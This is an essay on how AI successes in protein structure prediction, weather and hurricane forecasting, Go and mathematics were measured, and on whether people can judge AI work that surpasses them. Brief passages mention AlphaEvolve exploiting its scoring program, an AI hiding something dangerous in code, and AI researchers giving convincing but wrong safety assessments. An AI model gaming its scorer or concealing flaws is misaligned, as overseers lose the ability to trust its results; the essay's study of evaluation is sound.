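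Some of CASP's newer categories are also harder to mark because the ground truth is incomplete, although the assessment is still blind and independent. When a protein has several shapes, laboratories may have captured only a few of them. A prediction that matches none of the known shapes may therefore be a real shape that nobody has seen yet, and the assessors can't tell this apart from a mistake. For another target, the short flexible link between two parts of a bacterial protein, the assessors had two kinds of laboratory measurement. None of the 35 submissions came close to fitting both, and the ones that fitted one kind best did not rank highly on the other.

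AlphaFold made measurement easier in one respect, because it estimates the accuracy of each structure it predicts. For the 2024 round, one group produced about 8,000 alternative models per protein, and the organisers asked others to pick out the best. On a scale from 0 to 1, choosing by AlphaFold 2's own estimates typically gave a model 0.02 worse than the best available, while the best independent methods chose models about 0.05 worse. Biologists can rely on AlphaFold's estimates because comparisons with laboratory structures show how often they are right.

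The organisers focused the 2026 contest on its weak areas. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) lists immune complexes, RNA and DNA, small molecules, proteins with several shapes, and single proteins that are very large or have few known relatives. The Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026) shows that, at one point in the season, the organisers had released 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets.

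The results conference opened in Rome on 30 November. That day 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin had won several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects from their output. A first place does not show how accurate the immune predictions were. They may not be useful yet, like the models with which the first AlphaFold won in 2018.

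### How a forecast earns its score

Weather forecasters learn within days how accurate a forecast was. Comparing forecasts with the actual weather is called verification, and weather services have done it routinely for decades. But thermometers and rain gauges cover only a small part of the globe, so scientists combine observations with a physics-based model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere. This estimate is called an analysis. The best-known set of analyses, ERA5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), uses a consistent method for the years since 1979. Developers train most AI weather models on ERA5 and often score them against it too.

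The usual score for weather forecasts is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome across all points on the map. In 2023, GraphCast and two other AI models matched or beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on this score at up to ten days ahead. The score is reasonable for temperature or air pressure, which vary smoothly, but less suited to storms.

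Suppose a storm drops 10 mm of rain on the fifth cell in a row of ten map cells, and the other nine stay dry. Three forecasters tried to predict the rainfall.

| Forecast | Squared errors | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in the sixth cell | 100 in the fifth cell, 100 in the sixth | 20 | 4.5 mm |
| No rain anywhere | 100 in the fifth cell | 10 | 3.2 mm |
| 5 mm in both the fifth and sixth cells | 25 in each | 5 | 2.2 mm |

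When forecasts are scored cell by cell, one that predicts a storm but places it one cell off scores twice as badly as one that predicts a dry day. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the forecast loses marks once for missing the storm where it was and again for predicting one where it wasn't. Of the three, a forecast of light rain over a wide area, with no storm, scores best.

Blurring also lowers the average error. Suppose a forecaster knows that the storm is equally likely to hit the fifth or the sixth cell. Putting the whole storm in one cell gives a mean squared error of 0 half the time and 20 the other half, which averages 10. Putting 5 mm in both cells gives an error of 5 every time. So a program trained to reduce its squared error will tend to predict the average of the possible outcomes, even when that average is weather that never happens.

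Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, put this in general terms. Measure the weather so that its typical swing around the mean is 1. If the forecast's typical swing is σ and its correlation with the real weather is ρ, the expected mean squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is smallest when σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast that swings as much as real weather has an error of 0.80. One that swings only 60 per cent as much has an error of 0.64. The less predictable something is, the more a program gains by understating it.

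Small weather features are the least predictable, and squared error penalizes misplacing them the most. Under the formula in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), the penalty for misplacing a thunderstorm-sized feature by 50 km is more than a thousand times the penalty for misplacing a continent-sized wave by the same distance.

Three and a half days before the winter storm Eunice in February 2022, GraphCast predicted a storm that was too weak and too smooth. Subich's team changed the score used in training so that the penalty for a misplaced feature no longer shrank when GraphCast made the feature fainter. They then trained it further for about 26 days of computing on a single graphics chip, compared with about a year to train a similar model from scratch. The size of the smallest features that GraphCast rendered realistically fell from about 1,250 km to 160 km, and it predicted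 the strength of tropical cyclones better. So little extra training could hardly have taught GraphCast much new about the atmosphere, so the original score probably caused a good part of the problem.

Google DeepMind, which made GraphCast, knew about the problem. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), an essay from the company, describes how its weather team first improved the model against a single "progress metric" built from a few variables, such as surface temperature. When the model was good enough, the team moved to more than 1,300 metrics, inspired by the scorecard that ECMWF uses for its own forecasts. Adding metrics helps catch a model that does well on temperature and badly on wind, but it doesn't help with the double penalty if the new metrics also favor blurry forecasts.

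The team therefore tested the model on tasks that people use forecasts for, such as predicting the path of a cyclone and the strength of atmospheric rivers, the narrow bands of moist air that can cause floods. According to Subich and colleagues, GraphCast's developers also compared it extensively with optimally blurred forecasts to show that its lead did not come from smoothing alone.

AlphaEvolve had exploited its scoring program in much the same way when it produced a worthless polygon. In weather, though, meteorologists had been writing about the double penalty since the 1990s, so DeepMind's team could look up much of what might go wrong before GraphCast appeared in 2023.

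### Record heat and the choice of a yardstick

Global averages reveal little about how well a system forecasts rare events, which can kill people. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a location broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind in 2020. Neighbouring locations often belong to the same heatwave, so the number of separate events is much smaller.

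Over the whole year, most of the AI models tested beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. But on record-breaking events, HRES beat all of them at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further a temperature went beyond the old record, the more they underestimated it, as if there were a soft ceiling at the hottest weather in their training data. The AI models also tended to fail on the same events as each other.

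If forecasts are tested only on days when a record was broken, a forecaster who predicted record heat every day would score well. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. It is a selection effect because the outcome determines which forecasts are counted. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the cases in which a model had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still performed better.

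In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected to the comparison itself in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. The AI models in the earlier study were trained to minimize squared error, so each forecast estimated the average outcome, like the 5 mm in two cells. HRES simulates one way the weather might go, and such a simulation sometimes reaches a record, which an average almost never does, however good the model. They propose comparing probabilistic forecasts, which most weather services already issue.

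Weather services get probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly. If 15 of 50 forecasts show record heat, the stated chance is 30 per cent. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 30 per cent, this averages 0.21, and any other stated probability does worse. Saying 0 per cent or 60 per cent, for example, averages 0.30. Unlike squared error on the storm, this score gives a forecaster no reason to shade the forecast.

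Wessel's team compared two Google DeepMind ensemble systems with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble, using surface temperatures over land in 2022. The stronger system, WeatherNext 2, had a Brier score for record heat 24 per cent better than ECMWF's at three days ahead. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than all 50 ECMWF forecasts, compared with 9 to 17 per cent that were hotter than all of WeatherNext 2's.

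Raw output is a weak baseline because weather services correct it statistically before publishing it. After the researchers applied a standard correction, the physics-based ensemble missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2, but its Brier score improved by only 14 per cent.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that a single GraphCast forecast, read as a literal prediction, gives too little warning of record heat. Wessel and colleagues found that AI systems built to give probabilities do not share that weakness for heat. They tested only one variable in one year, so their result cannot be extended to record wind or rain without a similar test. They say it remains open how AI models will do on rare events such as tropical cyclones and extreme rainfall.

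The study judged forecasts against two ECMWF analyses, ERA5 and the starting conditions of HRES, which often disagree about where and when records were broken. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and the HRES data 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. Much of the difference lies in mountains and along coasts, where the finer HRES grid shows detail that ERA5 smooths away, and many of the unmatched cases are close to each other in time and place. But the choice of analysis changes the ranking of the models. The AI systems were clearly better when judged against the HRES data, on which their developers had tuned them. Against ERA5, most of their advantage disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble predicted records better at some hours.

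The team then checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 again forecast record heat better than the physics-based ensemble, by 10 per cent at three days and 19 per cent at three and a half. Even so, about half the station records were hotter than any forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble.

### Hurricanes

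Wallace Hogsett, of the US National Hurricane Center, told the National Weather Service that the centre and its partners tested AI tools thoroughly before using any in operational decisions. The centre's forecasters began using them as guidance during the 2025 hurricane season.

The National Hurricane Center's review of that season found that its official forecasts of storms' paths beat most models, though the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble was slightly better at short range. Forecasts of storm strength were less accurate than in the previous five years, particularly for the many storms that intensified quickly. DeepMind had trained its cyclone model on 45 years of storm records as well as general weather data. *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), from the Miami television station Local 10, reports that James Franklin, a retired chief forecaster at the centre,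 ranked DeepMind's model first that year for both path and strength in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific.

ECMWF's AI model predicted the tracks of storms better than ECMWF's own physics-based model, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that it had "basically" no skill at predicting their strength. A test of tracks alone would have made it look excellent. Blur may partly explain the weak result on strength, since a smoothed storm can keep its centre in the right place but lose its strongest winds.

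In September 2026, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* reported that DeepMind's model had made the season's most accurate track forecasts so far in both oceans, ahead of the official forecasts. The official forecasters can consult AI models, so on this measure the model was outperforming experts who could use its output. Franklin could establish this by measuring how far the forecast positions were from the storms' actual positions.

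### What the earlier work contributed

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have determined. Griffin and colleagues explain that the archive was so good because journals require authors to deposit a structure before publishing it and professional curators set the standards. Lupas and colleagues credit decades of effort and "many billions of dollars in public investment" for the data that made the breakthrough possible.

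Results on RNA give a rough idea of how much the data mattered. Many of the same research groups enter the contest's RNA category with similar methods, but deep learning there is still no better than older techniques. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the archive holds far fewer RNA structures. The comparison is imperfect because RNA is also held together differently. Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, similarly found that general-purpose AI agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search protein databases, and much worse when they couldn't.

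Good data and a good contest weren't enough, however, since both existed from 2002 to 2016, when scores did not improve. Progress resumed when statisticians found a better way to infer contacts from evolutionary records, and sped up when researchers began using deep learning to infer them. The earlier work can explain why a breakthrough was possible and why people recognised it within days, but not why it was DeepMind's team that made it.

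The dependence is more direct in weather. The AI systems that beat physics-based forecasts learned from ERA5, which ECMWF produced partly with a physics-based model. Most of them still start each forecast from conditions that a physics-based system has assembled.

The archives used to train the AI systems also supplied the answers for testing them. Without such an archive, developers lack the examples to build a system like AlphaFold, and outsiders would have no way to tell if someone built one another way. DeepMind's preference for problems with plenty of data therefore also steers it towards fields where outsiders can check its results. Griffin and colleagues call CASP a gold standard and add that it is hard to replicate quickly. Part of the difficulty is cost. CASP's organisers did not have to pay for their answers, because 56 laboratory groups were determining the 2024 structures for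 their own research. Weather services likewise already measure temperatures to make their forecasts.

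## What lesson do people draw from the record?

Jan Leike, John Wentworth and Joe Carlsmith have each written about whether people can judge the work that AI produces. They were asking whether people could safely have AI systems do alignment research, which is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They weren't trying to explain AI's record in games and science, but their answers lead to quite different readings of it. If Leike is right, the successes in Go and protein prediction are examples of a general pattern. Wentworth's argument suggests that they are a biased sample, and Carlsmith's that they are a good guide to only some kinds of work.

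### Leike's five examples

Leike was working on alignment at OpenAI when he published *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* in 2022. One of his reasons was that evaluating something is usually easier than generating it. If so, AI could do most of the research while people focused on judging it, with help from other AI systems.

He began with formal problems. Suppose someone has 100 switches and a long list of rules, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off". A computer can check almost instantly whether a given setting obeys every rule. Finding such a setting can be far harder, because there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible settings. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, and so are harder to solve than to check.

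Leike's other examples come from ordinary life. Spectators can see who is winning a match that they could never play in. Shoppers can compare smartphones that they couldn't build. Committees of researchers review a paper in a small fraction of the time it took to write. Companies spend much less time assessing their employees than the employees spend working, and if the assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them should be outcompeting the rest. This shows only that assessments carry some information, and Leike doesn't claim that they are perfect.

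He also listed exceptions. It is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether a file contains an encrypted dog. Shoppers can't check what is in a nutritional supplement without a laboratory, so that market often has many poor products.

Two of Leike's caveats matter more for AI. Work designed to fool the judge may be much harder to evaluate, and here he cited the simple exploits that beat superhuman Go programs. Evaluation may also be harder without feedback from the real world. If people suspect that an AI has hidden something dangerous in a program, they can't just run it to see what happens, and rewriting it may be easier than finding the flaw. Leike thought his examples strongly suggested, but didn't prove, that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do. He added that if it weren't,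 human researchers would be in trouble too, because anyone who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince the others.

Even if Leike's principle is true, it doesn't show that evaluation keeps pace with AI. He wrote that people with AI assistance have an advantage over "similarly smart AI generators", but keeping pace would mean evaluating AI that has surpassed people. AlphaGo surpassed people at Go, but the rules of the game determined who won, so nobody had to judge its moves.

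### Games worth watching

Leike wrote that any sport or game "worth watching" must be easy enough to judge that the audience can tell who is ahead and who is playing brilliantly, and hard enough to play well that the best players stand out.

This explanation is plausible, but it makes games weak evidence for a general principle. Contests that spectators can't follow aren't "worth watching", so people abandon them or never organise them. The contests that survive would therefore be easy to judge even if most other activities were not. Games do show that people can build easily judged contests when they want to, and Moult did much the same for protein prediction when he started CASP.

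Even Go doesn't fit the full claim. Everyone can see who has won at the end of a game, but the expert commentators on AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol struggled to tell who was ahead during play.

### What the NeurIPS committees agreed on

Academic research is a better test of the principle, because it has no final score and Leike calls it notoriously difficult to evaluate. He took his evidence from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time, which he called "an incredibly high agreement rate".

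Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the experiment behind this figure in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (2021). The conference's organisers picked a tenth of the submissions at random and gave each one to two committees, without telling the committees. The committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent.

Two committees that both reject most papers will often agree even if they decide at random. The committees in the experiment accepted 22.7 per cent of the papers on average. If each had accepted papers at random at that rate, both would have accepted 0.227² ≈ 5 per cent of them and both would have rejected 0.773² ≈ 60 per cent, so they would have agreed on about 65 per cent. At an acceptance rate of exactly a quarter, as in a similar experiment in 2014, random decisions would agree 62.5 per cent of the time.

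| Experiment | Actual agreement | Agreement by chance | Share of the gap between chance and perfect agreement that the committees closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, 166 papers | 74% | 62.5% | 31% |
| 2021, 882 papers | 77% | 65% | 35% |
| 2021, counting only the top-rated papers as accepted | About 94% | About 94% | 3% |

The last row is relevant to another of Leike's figures. He wrote that committees "agree on accepting oral/spotlight-rated papers 94% of the time", meaning the papers that committees rate highest and choose for talks. The number seems to come from a calculation that assumes the conference accepted only those papers. One committee would then have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common. Nearly all of the 94 per cent is agreement on papers that neither committee chose. When one committee picked a paper as a spotlight, the other rejected it more than half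 the time.

The reviewers still did better than chance. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49 per cent chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15 per cent for a paper that the first rejected. Some of the disagreement was also harmless, since 48 per cent of responses in a survey of the people who ran the committees called the disputed paper borderline. Leike's more modest point therefore holds, because about a hundredth of the effort produced a real signal.

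However, it is a weak signal for his larger purpose. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had rerun the process. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a fuller analysis of the same experiment, confirms that this was also true in 2014. The organisers expected a much more selective conference to be even more arbitrary. Reviewers were least consistent about which papers were outstanding, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people can recognise work that is better than their own.

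Agreement is also only a proxy for accuracy. In some of the disputed cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a close earlier result that the other had missed. If both had missed it, their agreement would have counted as a success for peer review.

### Leike's update

Leike, now at Anthropic, returned to the subject in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He was more optimistic about alignment than ever but reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though his team's research on helping people supervise AI had focused on them for much of 2025. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success, and experts can reasonably disagree about them.

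He also wrote that alignment was still in "easy mode" because AI models weren't yet really superhuman and people could read and understand what they produced. Once people no longer understand what the models do, he expected research to feel like improving a score that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Mathematics reached that point with the Riemann proof, but Lean could check that proof, and most fuzzy tasks have no similar tool.

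Leike's response to this problem is to make more of the work measurable. For example, his team uses one AI system to try to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third to grade the results, which gives an imperfect score for how well aligned a model is. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reported that AI systems working as researchers found ways to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks or auditing tools could detect. This success in alignment research also came where a measure already existed, and the paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

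### Problems that were easy to check to begin with

Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the examples behind the principle that verification is easier than generation are a biased sample. His *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) traces the intuition to people who have spent a lot of time thinking about P and NP. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. He therefore argues that the lesson should be "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation", which he called rather less impressive.

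His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a word and stops will do. But no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a program might check the whole numbers in turn and stop if it finds one that violates some conjecture. Anyone who could tell whether that program halts would know whether the conjecture is true.

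Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in the comments that most people's intuition comes from everyday life, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He thought that the halting example depended on borderline cases. It is easy to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall, but deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and a clear definition of "tall". A customer who received that pile could ask for a taller one, just as a customer who received a baffling program could tell the programmer to try again.

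Lean similarly rejects any proof it can't check. Another commenter made the related point that when computer scientists talk about verifying a solution, they mean checking it together with supporting evidence, and Wentworth's imaginary programmer had supplied none.

Wentworth answered that Christiano's everyday cases were also selected, because people notice, outsource and pay for the kinds of work that they find easy to check. He also worried that someone who wants to cheat a customer will look for a pile that fools both the customer and the customer's instruments. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't need to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if including an error meant death. He said that to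 delegate work to AI, people need only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a judge has to confirm a particular problem or show that there are none. It is very hard to show that a piece of software has no security holes, but usually easy to confirm a particular hole once someone has pointed it out. Christiano hoped that AI systems would find the problems and people would confirm them, which is how researchers exposed KataGo's weakness. But this method never establishes that no problems remain, and some of the most important questions about AI depend on whether any problem exists, such as whether a plan contains any hidden danger.

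Wentworth then raised a selection effect in the evidence. If there were many flaws that people couldn't recognise even when shown them, people would mostly not know about them, so the lack of known examples proves little. Christiano suggested looking in fields with a ground truth. For example, if someone claims that a program is insecure and a judge can't follow the reasoning, the claimant can prove it by breaking in. He had looked at a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

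This is a sensible test. Researchers can find out how often judges go wrong in measurable domains, whether or not those domains are typical. But using the results to predict how judges will do on a pension plan again raises the question of whether measurable domains are typical.

In 2024 Wentworth restated his view in *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, with examples from his own house. He wrote that if he picked a chair or a refrigerator at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed that would have been worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice.

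Several commenters objected that this was a different claim. A person can tell that a chair is comfortable without being able to make one, so checking can be easier than making even if checking isn't easy. This is a fair defence of Leike's principle as he stated it, but it doesn't help much with the claim that evaluation keeps pace. That claim requires people to judge AI's work accurately, and they may misjudge it even if checking it is easier than doing it.

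### Chollet on narrow goals

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, suggested why AI's successes might cluster in fields with good measures. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he wrote that if AI had succeeded only with narrow systems built for specific tasks, this was perhaps because researchers had been able to define their goal precisely and measure progress only in narrow settings. He regarded clear goals and benchmarks as among the strongest drivers of scientific progress. Jason Wei, another AI researcher, later called a similar idea "verifier's law".

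Wentworth's filter affects which examples people notice, while Chollet thinks good measures help cause the successes. If Chollet is right, fields without measures should have fewer successes as well as fewer visible ones. But he was writing about how to build more general intelligence, and he didn't ask whether people could evaluate systems that had surpassed them. He concluded that the field needed a better measure, and he proposed a set of abstract puzzles that test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

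The "narrow" part of his remark now looks wrong, because Claude, which found the Riemann proof, is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers ordinary questions. The part about measurement has held up better, since Claude's most famous success came in a field where a computer can check every step.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that how well people can evaluate work depends on the field, and he sorts research by the methods available for judging it. The entries in AI's record are easy to place in this scheme, though he didn't apply it to them.

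| Carlsmith's category | How people judge the work | His examples | Entries in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They check whether an agreed score improved | Predicting the next words of internet text | Go, chess, algorithms, protein structure, weather |
| Normal science | They run experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics | Biology, physics, mathematics | The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs |
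| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Philosophy, predicting the future, some political debate | None |

Mathematics belongs partly in each of the first two rows. Carlsmith notes that whether a proof is correct could count as a number-go-up question, and Lean has made that classification more natural. Nothing in the record falls in the last row.

He attributes the strong record of normal science to scientists' ability to test ideas against new data and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Fields that lack one or both tend to be harder to evaluate. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and theoretical physicists struggle to settle disputes that lead to no testable prediction. In conceptual research, people think and argue about a question but never see the answer, or don't see it in time to use it, and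 their disagreements tend to last.

Carlsmith sees some hope for the last category. Philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work even when they disagree about the answers, and he found AI systems already decent at philosophy. He places a lot of alignment research in the middle category, because researchers can experiment on AI models quickly and inspect their inner workings. He hopes AI could do huge amounts of this testable research, some of which would improve people's methods for judging the rest. He wanted to judge AI research at the level of the best human experts, which is a lower bar than the one that matters here, and he left open whether people could judge work far beyond that level.

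Critics object that the line between normal science and conceptual research is less clean than it looks. For example, two methods of timing how quickly brain cells reabsorb a chemical signal may disagree every time because one of them is timing something else. Repeating the experiments won't reveal this, so someone has to think of it. Carlsmith answers that his categories depend on how people judge an idea, not on how they come up with it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it belongs with normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

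The answer works for ideas that somebody has proposed, but less well when a scientist asks an AI whether an analysis is missing anything. The scientist can usually check a gap that the AI names, but checking a reply that nothing is missing is like trying to show that a program has no security holes.

Others doubt that experiments will be enough for the hardest parts of alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, so AI researchers could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone. A reader of Leike's update added that science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model will tend to make the same ones.

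Charlie Griffin, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, points out that a fuzzy question can become measurable later. It may be hard to judge today whether a research idea is good, but if the idea is meant to make an AI model more capable, its effect will eventually appear in benchmark scores or profits. For alignment, the decisive test might be to deploy a dangerous system and see whether there is a catastrophe. On this view, some fields are hard to evaluate because waiting for a clear result is too dangerous, even though one will come.

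### The inference in steps

The argument from AI's record to a general optimism about evaluation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems have surpassed the best people, or the best earlier methods, in board games, protein structure prediction, algorithm discovery, weather forecasting and mathematics.
2. In each of these fields, people could measure this accurately enough for outsiders to accept it.
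3. **Disputed:** the other fields in which AI will surpass people are about as easy to check as these.
4. Therefore people will generally be able to judge AI's work accurately after AI has surpassed them.

Premise 2 needs some qualification, because the measurements have missed real weaknesses and people have read too much into some of the results. But the main dispute is over premise 3. Wentworth's objection is a reason to reject it, since these fields may be on the list because they are easy to check. Carlsmith's scheme implies that premise 3 holds for much of science but fails for conceptual work.

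Leike's principle would apply to any field, whether or not that field resembles Go, so it could support the conclusion without premise 3, but only if it holds for AI much more capable than the people judging it. His examples don't include such AI. Anyone who bases the conclusion on the record therefore still needs premise 3, and whether that premise is true depends partly on why developers chose these fields.

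## Were these domains chosen because success could be measured?

Measurable fields may dominate the record for three reasons. Developers may have picked problems that came with a clear score, their training methods may have worked best on such problems, and outsiders may have noticed only the successes that someone could demonstrate. If developers avoided hard-to-measure fields, or couldn't train good systems for them, AI has probably not surpassed people there yet and there is little to evaluate. If people failed to recognise success, AI may already be better than them in fields where nobody can tell.

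### How Google DeepMind picks problems

Google DeepMind built the systems in five of the record's six fields, and its staff have explained several times how they choose what to work on. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis said a problem suits AI if it has far too many possible answers to try one by one, a "clear objective function (metric) to optimise against", and lots of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, a rule that decides the winner, and an endless supply of practice games, because a program that knows the rules can play against itself. A typical protein could take about 10^300 shapes, and AlphaFold's developers had roughly 170,000 laboratory structures to learn from.

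In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, Hassabis explained how these features work together. The program uses the data to learn which answers are plausible, then searches among those for the one with the best score. Without a score, it would have no way to guide the search. He added that solving the problem should have a huge impact, gave fusion energy, weather, materials and mathematics as examples, and said that "all of the problems we try to work on have those characteristics". This is direct evidence that the company selects for measurability.

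Griffin and colleagues write that problems that fail the test are often suitable for AI in principle but lack some of the inputs, and that the company stores these for later. Hassabis first heard about protein folding as a student, many years before AlphaFold. DeepMind's work on controlling the hot plasma in a fusion reactor depended on a fast, accurate simulator that its partners at EPFL, a Swiss university, had just built. The people Griffin and colleagues interviewed also favoured problems that give intermediate results, because a team working on something too hard gets no sign of whether it is improving.

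Teams can select for measurability within a field as well as between fields. Structural biologists ask what shape a protein folds into, how that shape moves as the protein works, and how the protein fits together with other molecules (Mohnen and Gans, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, 2026). Only the folding question could be stated cleanly as a computational problem, and AI answered it first. Importance doesn't easily explain this order, since drug designers need all three answers. Hassabis has said that protein structure is an important but small part of drug discovery, and that predicting a drug's toxicity and how the body absorbs it is in some ways more complicated (IISc's *Fireside Chat*, 2026). A simpler explanation, which may account for part of the order, is that the fold is the natural place to start.

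Even protein folding had a clear score only in a limited sense. A program can work out who won a finished game of Go, but nobody had a comparable formula for judging a predicted protein shape. Physics suggests that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest energy, but Mohnen and Gans note that no available scoring rule could reliably pick the right shape from the many wrong ones that scored almost as well. The dependable score was a prediction's distance from a structure determined in the laboratory, which for training meant one already in the public archive.

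### Why an easy check helps to train a system

Any program that can check answers automatically can be used to train a system as well as to test the finished one. In reinforcement learning, the system makes many attempts at a task, the program scores them, and training adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Wei generalized this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He wrote that the more verifiable a task is, the more easily developers can train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He listed five conditions that make a task verifiable. The table applies them to two entries in the record and to his example of a claim that is easy to make but slow to check, about a diet of only bison and broccoli.

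| Wei's condition | Proof in Lean | Protein structure | New diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Yes, if the protein has one stable shape | Only partly, since people weigh different health effects differently |
| A check takes seconds | Yes, for short proofs | Yes, if a laboratory has already solved the structure; otherwise months or years | No, it takes years |
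| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, up to the number of structures in the archive | Only with many volunteers |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | Yes, down to laboratory error | Poorly, since people stray from diets and fall ill for other reasons |
| Solutions can be ranked by how good they are | No, a proof passes or fails | Yes | Roughly |

Speed and scale matter because they determine how much feedback a system gets. If a check takes one second and a developer runs it on 1,000 computers, the system gets about 86 million scored attempts a day, whereas a three-year diet trial gives one result. The last condition, a graded score, matters because a system that is only marked right or wrong, and fails every time, can't learn which failures came close. Wei points out that developers can still get a graded score in such cases by averaging over many examples. For instance, a system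 that solves 40 problems in 100 is measurably better than one that solves 30.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, one of the two systems behind the silver-medal result at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, relied on the proof checker Lean both for training and for showing outsiders that its answers were correct. People had written few proofs in Lean for AlphaProof to learn from. Kohli describes how the team used a language model to translate ordinary mathematical problems into formal statements, which produced a large library of problems without solutions. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove millions of them. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the team used it to strengthen the language model, which could then solve harder problems. During the contest, AlphaProof trained in the same way on variations it had generated of the contest problems.

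At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said it was easier to see how AI would automate coding and mathematics, partly because people can verify the output, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). In some areas of natural science, he said, nobody may know whether a new compound or a prediction in physics is correct without an experiment, which takes longer. Claude's Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced that November, fits his remark about mathematics, but one success is weak evidence for a general rule.

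Wei's own evidence for the law is weaker than it looks. He observes that most of the benchmarks proposed for AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also says that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that benchmarks which don't would struggle to become popular. But a set of benchmarks that are nearly all easy to verify can't show that AI does worse on tasks that are hard to verify. That would take a comparison with hard-to-verify tasks, which rarely become benchmarks. The law is also hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and anyone can say that an unsolved task may not be possible.

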